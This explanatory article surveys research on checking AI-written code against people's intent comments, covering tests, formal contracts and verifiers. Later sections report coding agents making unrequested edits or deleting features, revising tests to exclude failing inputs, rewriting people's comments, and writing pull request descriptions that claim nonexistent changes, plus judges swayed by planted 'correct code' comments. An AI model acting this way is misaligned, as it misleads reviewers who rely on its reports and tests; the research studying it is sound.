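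When the programs all agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, down from 30%, and 5% on HumanEval, down from 11%. Some of the remaining MBPP errors may come from ambiguous exercises or faulty reference answers, but ambiguous requests are the ones that matter when checking code against an intent comment.

Generating more programs helps, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed 40% of the exercises with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. The cost for all 426 exercises rose from about $2 to $9 to $44. More random output also helped, presumably because the programs varied more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer errors on these exercises. It is unclear whether the remaining errors are more or less likely to be shared between programs.

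The researchers say their method produces no false positives, but this assumes that each description has exactly one correct program. The sensor comment has more than one, since a program that returns 40 and one that returns 30 both match it, even though they disagree. A disagreement also doesn't show which program is faulty, so the function the person plans to use may be correct.

Using a different model for the tests or the second program might make shared misreadings less common, but it can't eliminate them, since models learn from much of the same text and many people would misread the same sentence too. The person who wrote the comment could check whether concrete tests match what they meant, though that takes up some of the attention the method was intended to save.

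### Testing general properties

The tests so far each check one input. A property-based test checks a general rule on many inputs. It needs a property that should always hold and a generator that produces inputs. Hypothesis, a Python library, then searches for an input that breaks the rule. For the sensor comment's second sentence, such a test could be:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers(max_value=0))
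def test_rejects_small_n(readings, n):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        average_last(readings, n)
```

The first line generates lists of integers and values of n no greater than 0. By default, Hypothesis tries 100 combinations, and when one fails, it looks for a simpler input that also fails. This works well for comments because they usually state a rule and rarely give examples.

Models used to be poor at writing these tests. A 2023 study of 40 Python functions found that 41% of the generated tests ran without an error and passed, and they captured at most 21% of the documented properties. Agents that can run and revise their tests do much better.

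*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured recall with 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. The agents had to work out the correct behaviour from the documentation. A bug counted as found if a test failed on the faulty library and passed once that bug was removed. When prompted to write property-based tests, the models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%.

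The researchers made these bugs difficult on purpose by dropping or redesigning any problem that two reference models both solved completely, so recall on ordinary mistakes could be higher. But the scoring doesn't penalize the agent for a test that fails on both versions of the library, so the figures don't measure how many false alarms a person would receive.

Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs when the prompt only asked for a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first bug. It found 81% when told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification. Someone who checks code against an intent comment should therefore ask for tests of every statement in the comment.

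The prompt also changed the kind of mistake. In a sample of failures under the open-ended prompt, 59% involved a wrong expected value. With property-based tests, the expected rule was usually right, but the generated inputs didn't trigger the bug. In 31% of the sampled failures, the test filtered out the inputs that would have triggered it, and in another 31% the range of values was too narrow.

Different attempts often found different bugs. The best combination of model and prompt reliably found 87% of them, and adding the same model's tests from the other prompt raised this to 95%. All sixteen combinations together reached 99.5%. Repeated and varied testing can therefore make up for a poor choice of inputs. It is less likely to correct a misreading of the documentation, since the documentation here was clear enough for the researchers to define each bug.

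Two studies have run such agents on real software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent read the documentation and the code, and its prompt limited it to testing properties explicitly claimed for the code. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56.

The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a second ranking, 18 were valid. One bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values. The developers accepted a fix.

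Maaz and colleagues name ambiguous intent as a limitation. The agent reported that `LookupDict`, a class in the Requests library, does not behave like an ordinary Python dictionary. The name suggests that it should, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that this was never intended. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts, so even people can find it hard to decide whether such a mismatch is a bug.

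In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and reported 180 bugs. By publication, developers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. Developers had fixed 23 of the new ones.

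The documentation stated the property being checked in 78% of the agent's tests. Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results, which a tool that only looks for crashes or hangs would miss. For example, the manual for the database ArangoDB describes a function that replaces every occurrence of one piece of text with another. Given empty text, the function returned null and a warning instead of empty text.

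In a sample of 30 distinct failures from the agent's tests, only 9 (30%) were real bugs, so the low rejection rate doesn't mean that a failed test is usually right. For a simpler tool that never runs its own tests, 4 of 30 (13%) were real. Before reporting any of the 180 bugs, Naziri and colleagues had a model discard apparent false alarms, and they read and reproduced each bug themselves. The 56% in the earlier study is higher partly because the agent had already dismissed the failures it classified as false alarms.

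An agent that is allowed to revise its tests may exclude the inputs that reveal a failure. In one PyTorch session, the agent noticed and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. Anyone who ran only that test would conclude that the function was fine. People who rely on such an agent should therefore also see which inputs it excluded and why.

Some behaviour is hard to test even when the documentation is clear. The manual of cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs, explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but the program never shows how it interpreted a line. The agent therefore filled the file with 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and then added the line in question. An error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting. The sensor function is easier to test because it returns its result directly.

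Property-based tests still don't settle what "the last n readings" means. One possible property is that adding an older reading to the front of a list that already has n readings never changes the average. This holds if the comment means the last n readings of any kind, but not if it means the last n valid ones, so a model has to choose a meaning before it can write the test. Another property, that the average lies between the smallest and largest valid readings, holds under both meanings, so both 40 and 30 would pass its test.

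## Turning the comment into a formal contract

A property-based test usually covers one aspect of the right answer, while a contract can cover all of it. A contract has a precondition, which must hold before a function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list isn't empty, and the postcondition is that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every number in it. If the postcondition didn't require the result to be in the list, the function could satisfy the contract by returning any number larger than those in the list.

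### Assertions and proofs

The simplest way to use a contract is as a runtime assertion, a line of code that checks the postcondition whenever the function runs and stops the program if the postcondition is false. Assertions work in ordinary languages such as Python. They don't require an expected output for each input, so they can also check the function's results in real use. But an assertion detects a mistake only when the function runs on an input that triggers the mistake.

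A verifier instead tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every input that meets the precondition. Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, turns the code and the contract into logical formulas, which a solver tries to prove. Loops also need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of a method that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. The postcondition is that the total s equals n(n + 1)/2, and the main invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2, where i is the last number added.

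Before the loop, i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds. Each pass adds the next number, i + 1, which makes the new total

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.

This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so the invariant still holds. The loop stops when i = n, which gives the postcondition. Dafny does this algebra itself once someone supplies the invariant. The result holds for every n, including values nobody would think to test.

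### Two contracts for one comment

The first sentence of the sensor comment has two meanings, so it has two possible postconditions. In Python, with `result` as the returned value, they are:

```python
# Meaning 1: take the last n readings, then drop the invalid ones
chosen = [r for r in readings[-n:] if is_valid(r)]
assert result == sum(chosen) / len(chosen)

# Meaning 2: drop the invalid readings, then take the last n
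chosen = [r for r in readings if is_valid(r)][-n:]
assert result == sum(chosen) / len(chosen)
```

For the readings 10, 99, 30 and 50 with n = 3, the first postcondition requires 40 and the second requires 30. The code returns 40, so it satisfies only the first. The postconditions differ only in the order of two steps. The writer of the English sentence could leave that order unspecified, but anyone who writes the full postcondition has to specify it. If a model writes the contract, it sets the order, and the person may never notice.

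Dafny would also expose the case that the comment omits, where none of the chosen readings is valid. It rejects a division unless it can prove that the divisor isn't zero, so somebody has to decide what happens in that case.

The contract might omit the comment's second sentence, which explicitly requires a ValueError whenever n is below 1. The code would violate a contract that included this requirement. But a model could instead write the precondition n ≥ 1. The contract would then require nothing for smaller n, and a verifier could approve the function even though it doesn't raise the error.

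Another weakness of the first postcondition is that it nearly repeats the code. It even copies the quirk that `readings[-0:]` means the whole list, so for n = 0 it accepts the wrong answer. A contract is a better check when it describes the result differently from the code, as the contract for the largest number does. The sensor function is so short that its contract is hardly simpler than the function.

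### Correct and strong enough

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list, and the contract requires only that the output be in ascending order. As Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck*, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this contract, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A verifier would approve the program. To rule it out, the contract must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

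Every correct sorting program satisfies the flawed contract, so checking it against correct programs would never reveal the problem. It also needs a check against wrong ones. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, measured both. They call the task nl2postcond. Given a correct program and a set of test inputs, they count a postcondition as correct if it holds for the program's output on every input. They then collect faulty programs and calculate

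strength = faulty programs that violate the postcondition on at least one input / all faulty programs.

A postcondition that is always true is perfectly correct and has a strength of 0. One that is always false rejects every faulty program, but every correct program too. (Many papers call these two qualities soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. Lahiri calls a contract sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, while Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call it sound if it accepts nothing wrong.)

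Endres and colleagues found a trade-off between how often postconditions were correct and how many faulty programs they rejected. On 164 Python exercises, 63% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct when the prompt asked for the full behaviour, and the correct ones rejected 85% of faulty programs on average. When the prompt asked for only one aspect of the behaviour, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected 52% of faulty programs. Nearly half of a labelled sample of these simpler postconditions checked the type of the result, and these rejected only 27% of faulty programs.

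The researchers also tried the method on 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs in Java projects. For 64 of them (12%), GPT-4 or an open model called StarChat wrote at least one postcondition that passed every test on the repaired code and failed a test on the faulty code. In one case, the comment gave the number of characters to display per line. GPT-4 turned this into a postcondition that no line is longer than that width, and the faulty code violated it.

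The total of 64 bugs combines results from two models and two prompts, with ten postconditions per function for each pairing of model and prompt. The best single pairing caught 47. The method relied on the repaired code to identify correct postconditions, which made up at most 39% of GPT-4's output, and on the projects' own tests to trigger the bugs. A person checking new code has no repaired version and no tests known to trigger its bugs. However, today's models are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023.

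Lahiri describes a way to test a contract's strength before any code exists. The test takes an example input with its correct output, changes the output, and checks whether the contract still accepts the changed output. This exposed a flaw in a Dafny contract that expert reviewers had labelled strong. GPT-4 had written the contract for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element in the result to be in both lists, but didn't require every shared element to be in the result, so an empty result always satisfied it.

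Even careful contracts can have such gaps. Lahiri gives a postcondition for a user who wants removing duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to produce 1, 3, 4. It requires that each number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that each number that occurs exactly once in the input be in the result. The list 1, 1, 3, 4 meets both conditions, although it contains a duplicate.

### Comparing the comment, contract and code

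Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, check all three descriptions of a function against one another. (This is a different Sun from the Linux kernel study.) Their tool starts with a docstring, a Dafny contract and the code, and it runs six checks:

| Start from | Compare with | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Contract | Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract |
| Contract | Code | GPT-4 writes new code from the contract, and the two programs must agree on five inputs |
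| Docstring | Code | GPT-4 writes new code from the docstring, and the two programs must agree on five inputs |
| Docstring | Contract | GPT-4 writes a new contract, and Dafny must prove the two contracts equivalent |
| Contract | Docstring | GPT-4 writes a new docstring and judges whether the two mean the same |
| Code | Docstring | GPT-4 writes a new docstring and judges whether the two mean the same |

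With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs and none of 240 variants with planted errors. Much of its ability to detect errors came from generating a new contract from the docstring. When the researchers weakened only the contract, this check rejected all 60 cases. The reverse check, from contract to docstring, rejected only 13, because GPT-4 tended to accept two docstrings unless they directly contradicted each other. Generating code from the weakened contract caught 16, presumably because GPT-4 often guessed what the contract was for and wrote the right program anyway.

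Clover requires a docstring that determines a single output for every input, but the sensor comment doesn't do this. If someone ran Clover on it anyway, GPT-4 could choose meaning 1 for one contract and meaning 2 for another. Dafny would then fail to prove them equivalent, which would be a useful warning. But the check passes if any of ten attempts succeeds, so Clover might well approve a contract with either meaning.

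### A contract that resembles English

A person can confirm a contract more easily if it looks like the original request. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed such a language for Ansible, a system for configuring computers remotely. One request is to move the file at `/scratch/file.txt` to `/home/user/data.txt`. The formal version is:

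```text
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The added word "remote" specifies which computer each path is on, since Ansible runs on one machine and configures others. Once the person confirms this query, a verifier called Astrogator compares the effects it describes with those of the model-written program.

In the evaluation, six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 49 came from one file-copying task. The file was supposed to be copied within the remote machine, but these programs copied it from the controlling machine. Astrogator accepted them on the assumption that the file there had the right contents. It reports such assumptions for the user to review, but the evaluation did not include that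 review. Excluding this task lowers the false acceptance rate from 7.6% to 2.4%.

Most of the false rejections happened because the formal meaning of a query was too narrow. In one task, for example, Astrogator required a web address to end in ".git", although the address also works without it.

The researchers wrote all 21 queries by hand, so these rates don't include mistakes a model would make translating the request. They also doubt that the approach would suit a general-purpose language such as Python, because a readable query language would either restrict what people can ask for or need as much low-level detail as code.

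### How well models write contracts now

Agarwal and colleagues tested the translation step on 581 programming contest problems. Models wrote contracts for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The researchers checked each contract against valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong outputs, including cases that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and GPT-5.3 Codex's did so on 57.8%. In a simple example of a contract that is too weak, the task asks for the *first* position of a number in a sorted list, but the contract accepts any position where the number occurs.

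Writing the contract can be harder than writing the code. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong contract, it solved 153 (82%) in Python. Some of this difference may be because the contracts were written in Verus, which is rarer than Python. The same model judged 191 of its own faulty contracts and approved 49 (26%).

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Claude Opus 5 produced an acceptable contract on the first attempt for 57.7% of 300 problems. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did so for 65.7%. The prompts included example inputs and outputs, which many intent comments lack. On a separate benchmark, adding such examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 42.1% to 85.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 77.8% to 86.2%. Adding an example or two to an intent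 comment may therefore produce a much better contract.

Experts then reviewed 100 of the trained models' contracts that had passed all the automatic checks and found 10 wrong. Every error was in the part that defines valid inputs, which is also where the sensor contract could lose its ValueError. Each contract in the study has two versions of its postcondition, one suited to proofs and one that can run on tests, and a proof can show that the two agree. In 9 of the 300 benchmark problems, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof did not reveal it.

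A model that sees the code can also get the contract wrong by describing what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by giving them a requirement and a C program that might or might not meet it. Only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs got a contract that matched the requirement and exposed the fault. When a faulty program passed verification, it was usually because the contract described the program's wrong behaviour. For GPT-5.5, this was the reason in 27 cases, and a contract that was too weak was the reason in 6.

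In the same study, the verifier often failed to prove correct programs. With GPT-5.5's contracts, 126 of 500 correct programs passed (25%), compared with 33 of 903 faulty ones (4%). If one program in ten is faulty, then at these rates a program that passes has a 1.6% chance of being faulty, and one that fails has a 12.5% chance, barely above the original 10%. A proof is therefore good evidence here that a program is correct, but a failed proof is almost no evidence that it is faulty. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning and stopped each verification after 30 seconds, so allowing reasoning and more time would probably improve the results.

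Some of the successful proofs were also close to circular. One program computed the number of cells in a diamond-shaped pattern as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the contract. The verifier proved it at once, but this showed only that the program computes its own formula. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 wrote a contract that described how the pattern grows at each step, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

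It therefore seems sensible to have the model write the contract from the comment before it sees the code, but the evidence is mixed. When a prompt made the models reason about the requirement first, the number of useful contracts for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709. In the Defects4J experiment, GPT-4 caught 47 bugs when it saw the faulty code and 35 when it didn't, probably because comments in real projects omit so much. In both experiments, though, the model could still adapt its contract to the code. A stricter method would finalize the precondition and postcondition first, then let the model add only loop invariants.

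### Translating the contract back

Amster and colleagues built a tool, also called claimcheck, to find contracts that don't match their requirements. It uses two language model calls:

1. One model receives the contract, but not the requirement, and describes in plain English what the contract guarantees.
2. A second model receives the requirement and this description, but not the contract, and judges whether they express the same guarantee.

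The requirement is hidden because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to read the contract as describing sorting, and may overlook what is missing. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract describes an array without its last element. The first model described the contract accurately, and the second detected the conflict with the requirement. Clover already included a similar check, but its developers never compared it with showing one model both texts.

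The claimcheck benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Of these, 362 use Dafny contracts from Clover's dataset, and the rest use mathematical theorems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, three languages for computer-checked proofs. Researchers usually create mismatched pairs by editing a correct pair, so a model could score well by detecting which statements look edited. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues added 1,029 rewrites that change a statement's form but keep its meaning, for example by adding a condition that is always true.

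They scored each method by its mean recall, the average of the share of matching pairs it approved and the share of mismatched pairs it rejected. Approving everything would score 50%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the scores were:

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call with both texts | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Single call, plus a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
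| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formal statement | 91.7% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| claimcheck | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

All 182 defective Dafny pairs in the benchmark pass Dafny's verifier, so someone who relied on the verifier alone would have accepted them all.

The second row is the fairer baseline because claimcheck's judge receives the same list. Claimcheck beats it mostly by approving more of the matching pairs. On Lean, however, claimcheck caught fewer mismatches than the single call with the list (88% versus 96%). When the researchers let the first model see the requirement, claimcheck missed more mismatches in every language, which supports their reason for hiding it.

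With a stronger judge, the advantage nearly disappears. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% with a single call. With the back-translation added, its score was within one point of its score with the list, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In this comparison, the judge also saw the formal statement. That setup did worse than the blind version with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the blind version might keep a small advantage.

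When few contracts are wrong, false alarms make up a large share of a checker's rejections. On Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 8% of the matching contracts. If 10% of contracts were wrong, as in the experts' sample from *AuXSpec*, about 56% of its rejections would be correct.

For the sensor function, the first model might describe meaning 1 as "the average of the valid readings among the last n" and meaning 2 as "the average of the n most recent valid readings". The judge could reasonably approve either, because the comment allows both. But each description has only one meaning, so someone who wanted 30 and read the first description closely could see that it was wrong. If the translation is accurate, it may be more useful to that person than the verdict.

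### What formalising changes

Lahiri argues that turning intent into formal specifications is the key challenge for reliable AI-written code. Models write code faster than people can review it. Verification tools have matured over decades, but they cannot check code until someone supplies a specification. Language models could help write specifications, from a few tests at the points most open to misreading to a full contract where reliability matters most. Lahiri also accepts that only the user can decide whether a specification is right, and calls validating them the central bottleneck.

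The recent results mostly support this. GPT-5.3 Codex often wrote a wrong contract for a problem that it could solve in code. Proof is also still an obstacle, since three quarters of the correct C programs failed verification with GPT-5.5's contracts. Proof may be getting easier, because AI proof agents helped Wang, Yuan and colleagues prove a reference program correct for all 300 of their benchmark problems.

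With a formal contract, a person or model still has to compare natural language with something formal. The verifier checks the code against the contract, but the person or model has to check the contract against the comment, instead of checking the code against the comment directly.

Judging whether a contract matches a comment isn't clearly easier than judging whether a short program does. In Farrag's audited tests, current models that read short programs directly had a mean recall of about 94%. The best results for judging formal statements are between 93% and 96%, though the models and tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

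A contract still has advantages. The verifier handles the reasoning about the code, which the judges that Jin and Chen studied often got wrong. The contract can also be much shorter than the code, which leaves less to compare with the comment. A fast sorting program may have dozens of lines, while its contract needs only two conditions. The sensor function is too short to benefit from this second advantage.

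The person also needs to confirm a contract only once, unless their intent changes. When models rewrite the function, the verifier can check each new version without anyone having to interpret the English again. For example, choosing meaning 2 for the sensor function would rule out the present code and any later version that returned 40.

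## When the model also writes the comments

A comment is evidence of what the person wants only if it comes from the person. Suppose a coding agent finishes the sensor function and then tidies up the docstring:

```python
def average_last(readings, n):
    """Return the average of the valid readings among the last n.
    If n is 0, use the whole list."""
```

The comment accurately describes the code, so a judge or a set of generated tests would find no conflict. Someone who saw only the verdict would not learn that the ValueError they asked for is now missing from both the comment and the code.

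A check might pass 95% of good functions and 10% of bad ones when it compares them with the person's own comment. By Bayes' rule, as in document testing, a pass then multiplies the odds that the function does what the person wants by the ratio of these rates, 9.5. If a model instead wrote the comment by accurately describing the finished code, the same check would pass about 95% of both groups, so the ratio would be about 1 and the person would learn almost nothing from a pass. A failure would usually mean that the model had described its code badly, as models often do. The new docstring could still help a person who reads it and does the checking themselves, because "use the whole list" might surprise someone who wanted an error.

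### How a person's comment loses its standing

An agent can rewrite the comment to fit the code. Some of the tools described earlier do this on purpose to repair a mismatch. No study seems to have counted how often coding agents rewrite people's comments unprompted, but agents do edit things that need no editing. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested agents by telling them to review and fix five correct pull requests (proposed changes to a project, each with a description). Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits in 64% of runs, Fable 5.1 in 80% and Sonnet 5.5 in 100%. In the other 20% of its runs, Fable removed the new feature. When the agents worked with an outside checker, which found nothing to fix, they left the change alone in all 75 runs.

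An agent can also expand a short request with its own assumptions. In the case study *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent turned a request and one round of clarification into a specification for changes to 110 files. It then repeatedly compared the specification with the existing code and corrected the specification. After 14 rounds and about 85 corrections, the specification was 55 pages long, covered 160 files, and became the reference for all later work. Many of the corrections were useful because they added dependencies the agent had overlooked. But if the agent had written the wrong meaning of "the last n readings" into the specification, every later check would have enforced it as a requirement.

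People may not notice such additions. According to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), most users of specification tools read only part of the specifications or leave the review to agents.

Finally, the agent may surround the person's comment with its own. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured the share of comment lines in newly added code. The median was 7.6% for Claude Code, 6.5% for GitHub Copilot and 4.2% for Cursor, while the median change by OpenAI Codex, Devin or a human programmer contained no comments. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) has a category for excessive documentation in agents' patches, which includes docstring changes that the accepted fix didn't need and comments on obvious code. After a few rounds of such edits, the person's comment looks the same as the many unrequested ones around it.

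### Descriptions that don't match the change

Agents also write the descriptions of their pull requests, and reviewers rely on these to understand the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task.

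The three parts measure whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored that low.

The formula doesn't consider what the code does, so it misses many false descriptions. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the published rates imply that they found 42 serious mismatches. The score flagged 31 pull requests, including 23 of those 42. It missed the other 19, which are 3.3% of the 569 pull requests it passed. At that rate, about 4.6% of all the descriptions would be seriously wrong. The sample contained unusually many low scores, so the true figure is probably lower, but higher than 1.7%.

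The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that were wrong in whole or in part. Of these, 45.4% described changes that the code did not contain, the equivalent of an over-promise. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. The score flagged 8.7% of Copilot's pull requests but 0.4% of Devin's, and 74% of Copilot's faulty descriptions described changes that didn't exist. Some of these may be abandoned work rather than false reports, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

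Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. But Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged ones, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Without Copilot, the published counts give a much smaller gap, with acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged pull requests and 83% for the others.

Flagged pull requests also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. A few extreme cases seem to account for part of this gap. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged pull requests in the flagged group, and these averaged about 34 hours, compared with 13 for unflagged ones. Codex was the only agent for which the difference was statistically significant. Both links remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Even so, an agent that describes its work badly may also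 have done the work badly, so reviewers may be reacting to the work rather than the description.

### Why similarity scores look better

Two other studies drew on the same dataset and found that agents describe their changes about as well as people do. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. They used models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the similarity of a description u and a code change v by the angle between them:

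similarity = u·v / (|u| |v|).

With the embedding model CodeBERT, the average was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. Agents also scored slightly higher on a simple measure of shared words.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found a more mixed pattern. For individual commits, agents' messages matched the code more closely than people's did (a median of 0.72 compared with 0.68). For whole pull requests, agents' descriptions scored slightly lower than people's (0.86 compared with 0.88). But the pull request score compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so an agent that claimed the same nonexistent change in both would score well.

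These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues. An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, so the comment "Raises ValueError if n is less than 1" is close to code that mentions `n` and ValueError, whether or not the code raises the error in the right case. Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as a detector, and it flagged 60% of all pull requests. On the hand-labelled sample, 8.3% of its flags were correct, compared with 7% expected from random flagging. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not capture factual correctness.

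The samples and the questions differ too. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, which would exclude 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged. A problem that affects a few descriptions in a hundred barely changes an average. Gong and colleagues did not study pull requests by people, so they don't show that agents are less accurate than human programmers.

### Detecting a wrong commit message

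A language model could read the commit message and the code change together, as the judges described earlier do with comments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different Zhang from the RustC4 paper) built a benchmark to test this, *CodeFuse-CommitEval*. They started from 50,000 real commits and had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify the messages in seven ways: naming the wrong function, file or component, changing the operation (such as "add" to "remove"), changing the stated purpose, omitting a significant change, or adding one that never happened. After automatic filtering, 32,160 original messages and 19,967 falsified ones remained. The researchers checked 700 of the falsified ones by hand, and all but 6 were wrong.

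Six open models then judged each message. The paper reports that on average they caught 85.95% of the false messages but recognised only 63.8% of the true ones, with a precision of 80.28%. The "true" and "false" labels appear to be swapped, because each model's reported precision follows from its other figures only if the class being detected has 32,160 members, which is the number of true messages. The models therefore seem to have accepted about 86% of true messages and caught about 64% of false ones. This also fits the finding that 1,272 of the 1,507 messages that all six models misjudged were false.

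On this reading, the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20B, caught 80% of false messages and wrongly flagged 11% of true ones. If 2% of messages were false, only about 13% of its flags would be correct. Llama 3.1 8B caught 22% of false messages.

The models were worse at detecting false purposes than wrong files, components or operations. A reader can compare a file name directly with the change, but the reason for a change often isn't visible in the code. Purpose can still matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues recall a 2018 attack on event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, in which the commit message described a routine update but the commit added a component that stole the keys to people's Bitcoin wallets.

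### Comments that sway a judge

A model-written comment inside the code can also affect how a judge assesses the code itself. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 programming contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one faulty program for each problem. They removed all existing comments and asked six models whether each program solved its problem. Then they added comments that had no effect on what the program did. These are the results for Python:

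| Comment added | GPT-4o, false rejection | GPT-4o, false acceptance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false rejection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 36.9% | 35.8% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 7.8% | 49.0% | 17.2% | 34.7% |
| Author is an expert | 15.4% | 39.2% | 36.8% | 18.7% |
| Author is a beginner | 20.4% | 29.0% | 46.8% | 13.2% |
| Wrong description of the task | 39.5% | 17.5% | 51.3% | 14.5% |

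The words "correct code" raised false acceptance by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 25 for Llama 3.1 70B (from 16.5% to 41.9%). Claims of expertise had little effect, but claims of inexperience made both models in the table stricter.

The last row is partly a success, since a comment that describes the wrong task is inconsistent with the code. But the judges were given the true task and were supposed to assess the program against it. A judge may therefore reject a correct function because a model wrote inaccurate comments around it.

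Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging each program. This cut the extra false acceptances caused by "correct code" from 11.7 to 6.7 points, but overall accuracy on the uncommented programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. *CodeCrash* (2025) asked models to predict a program's output and found that they readily trusted plausible but misleading hints in comments, though larger and newer models were more robust.

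Confident wording has a similar effect. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers and added a note to the prompt, not the code, saying that the first was confident in tone and the second hesitant. On code generation tasks, the note raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy from 61% to 93% when the first answer was right, and lowered it from 44% to 8% when the second was right. This is a very small model, but a GPT model of unstated version also shifted towards the answer described as confident. It was tested only with the right answer first, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 89%.

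All the models that Moon and colleagues tested are now old, and no one seems to have repeated their experiment with models released in 2026. Farrag's replication shows how much error rates can change between model generations. The closest recent evidence is *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well eight models found security flaws in functions when only the text around the code changed. When C and C++ code was credited to a security expert instead of a new junior developer, the share of flaws found changed by less than 5 percentage points for GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell by 13 to 24 points for the five open models.

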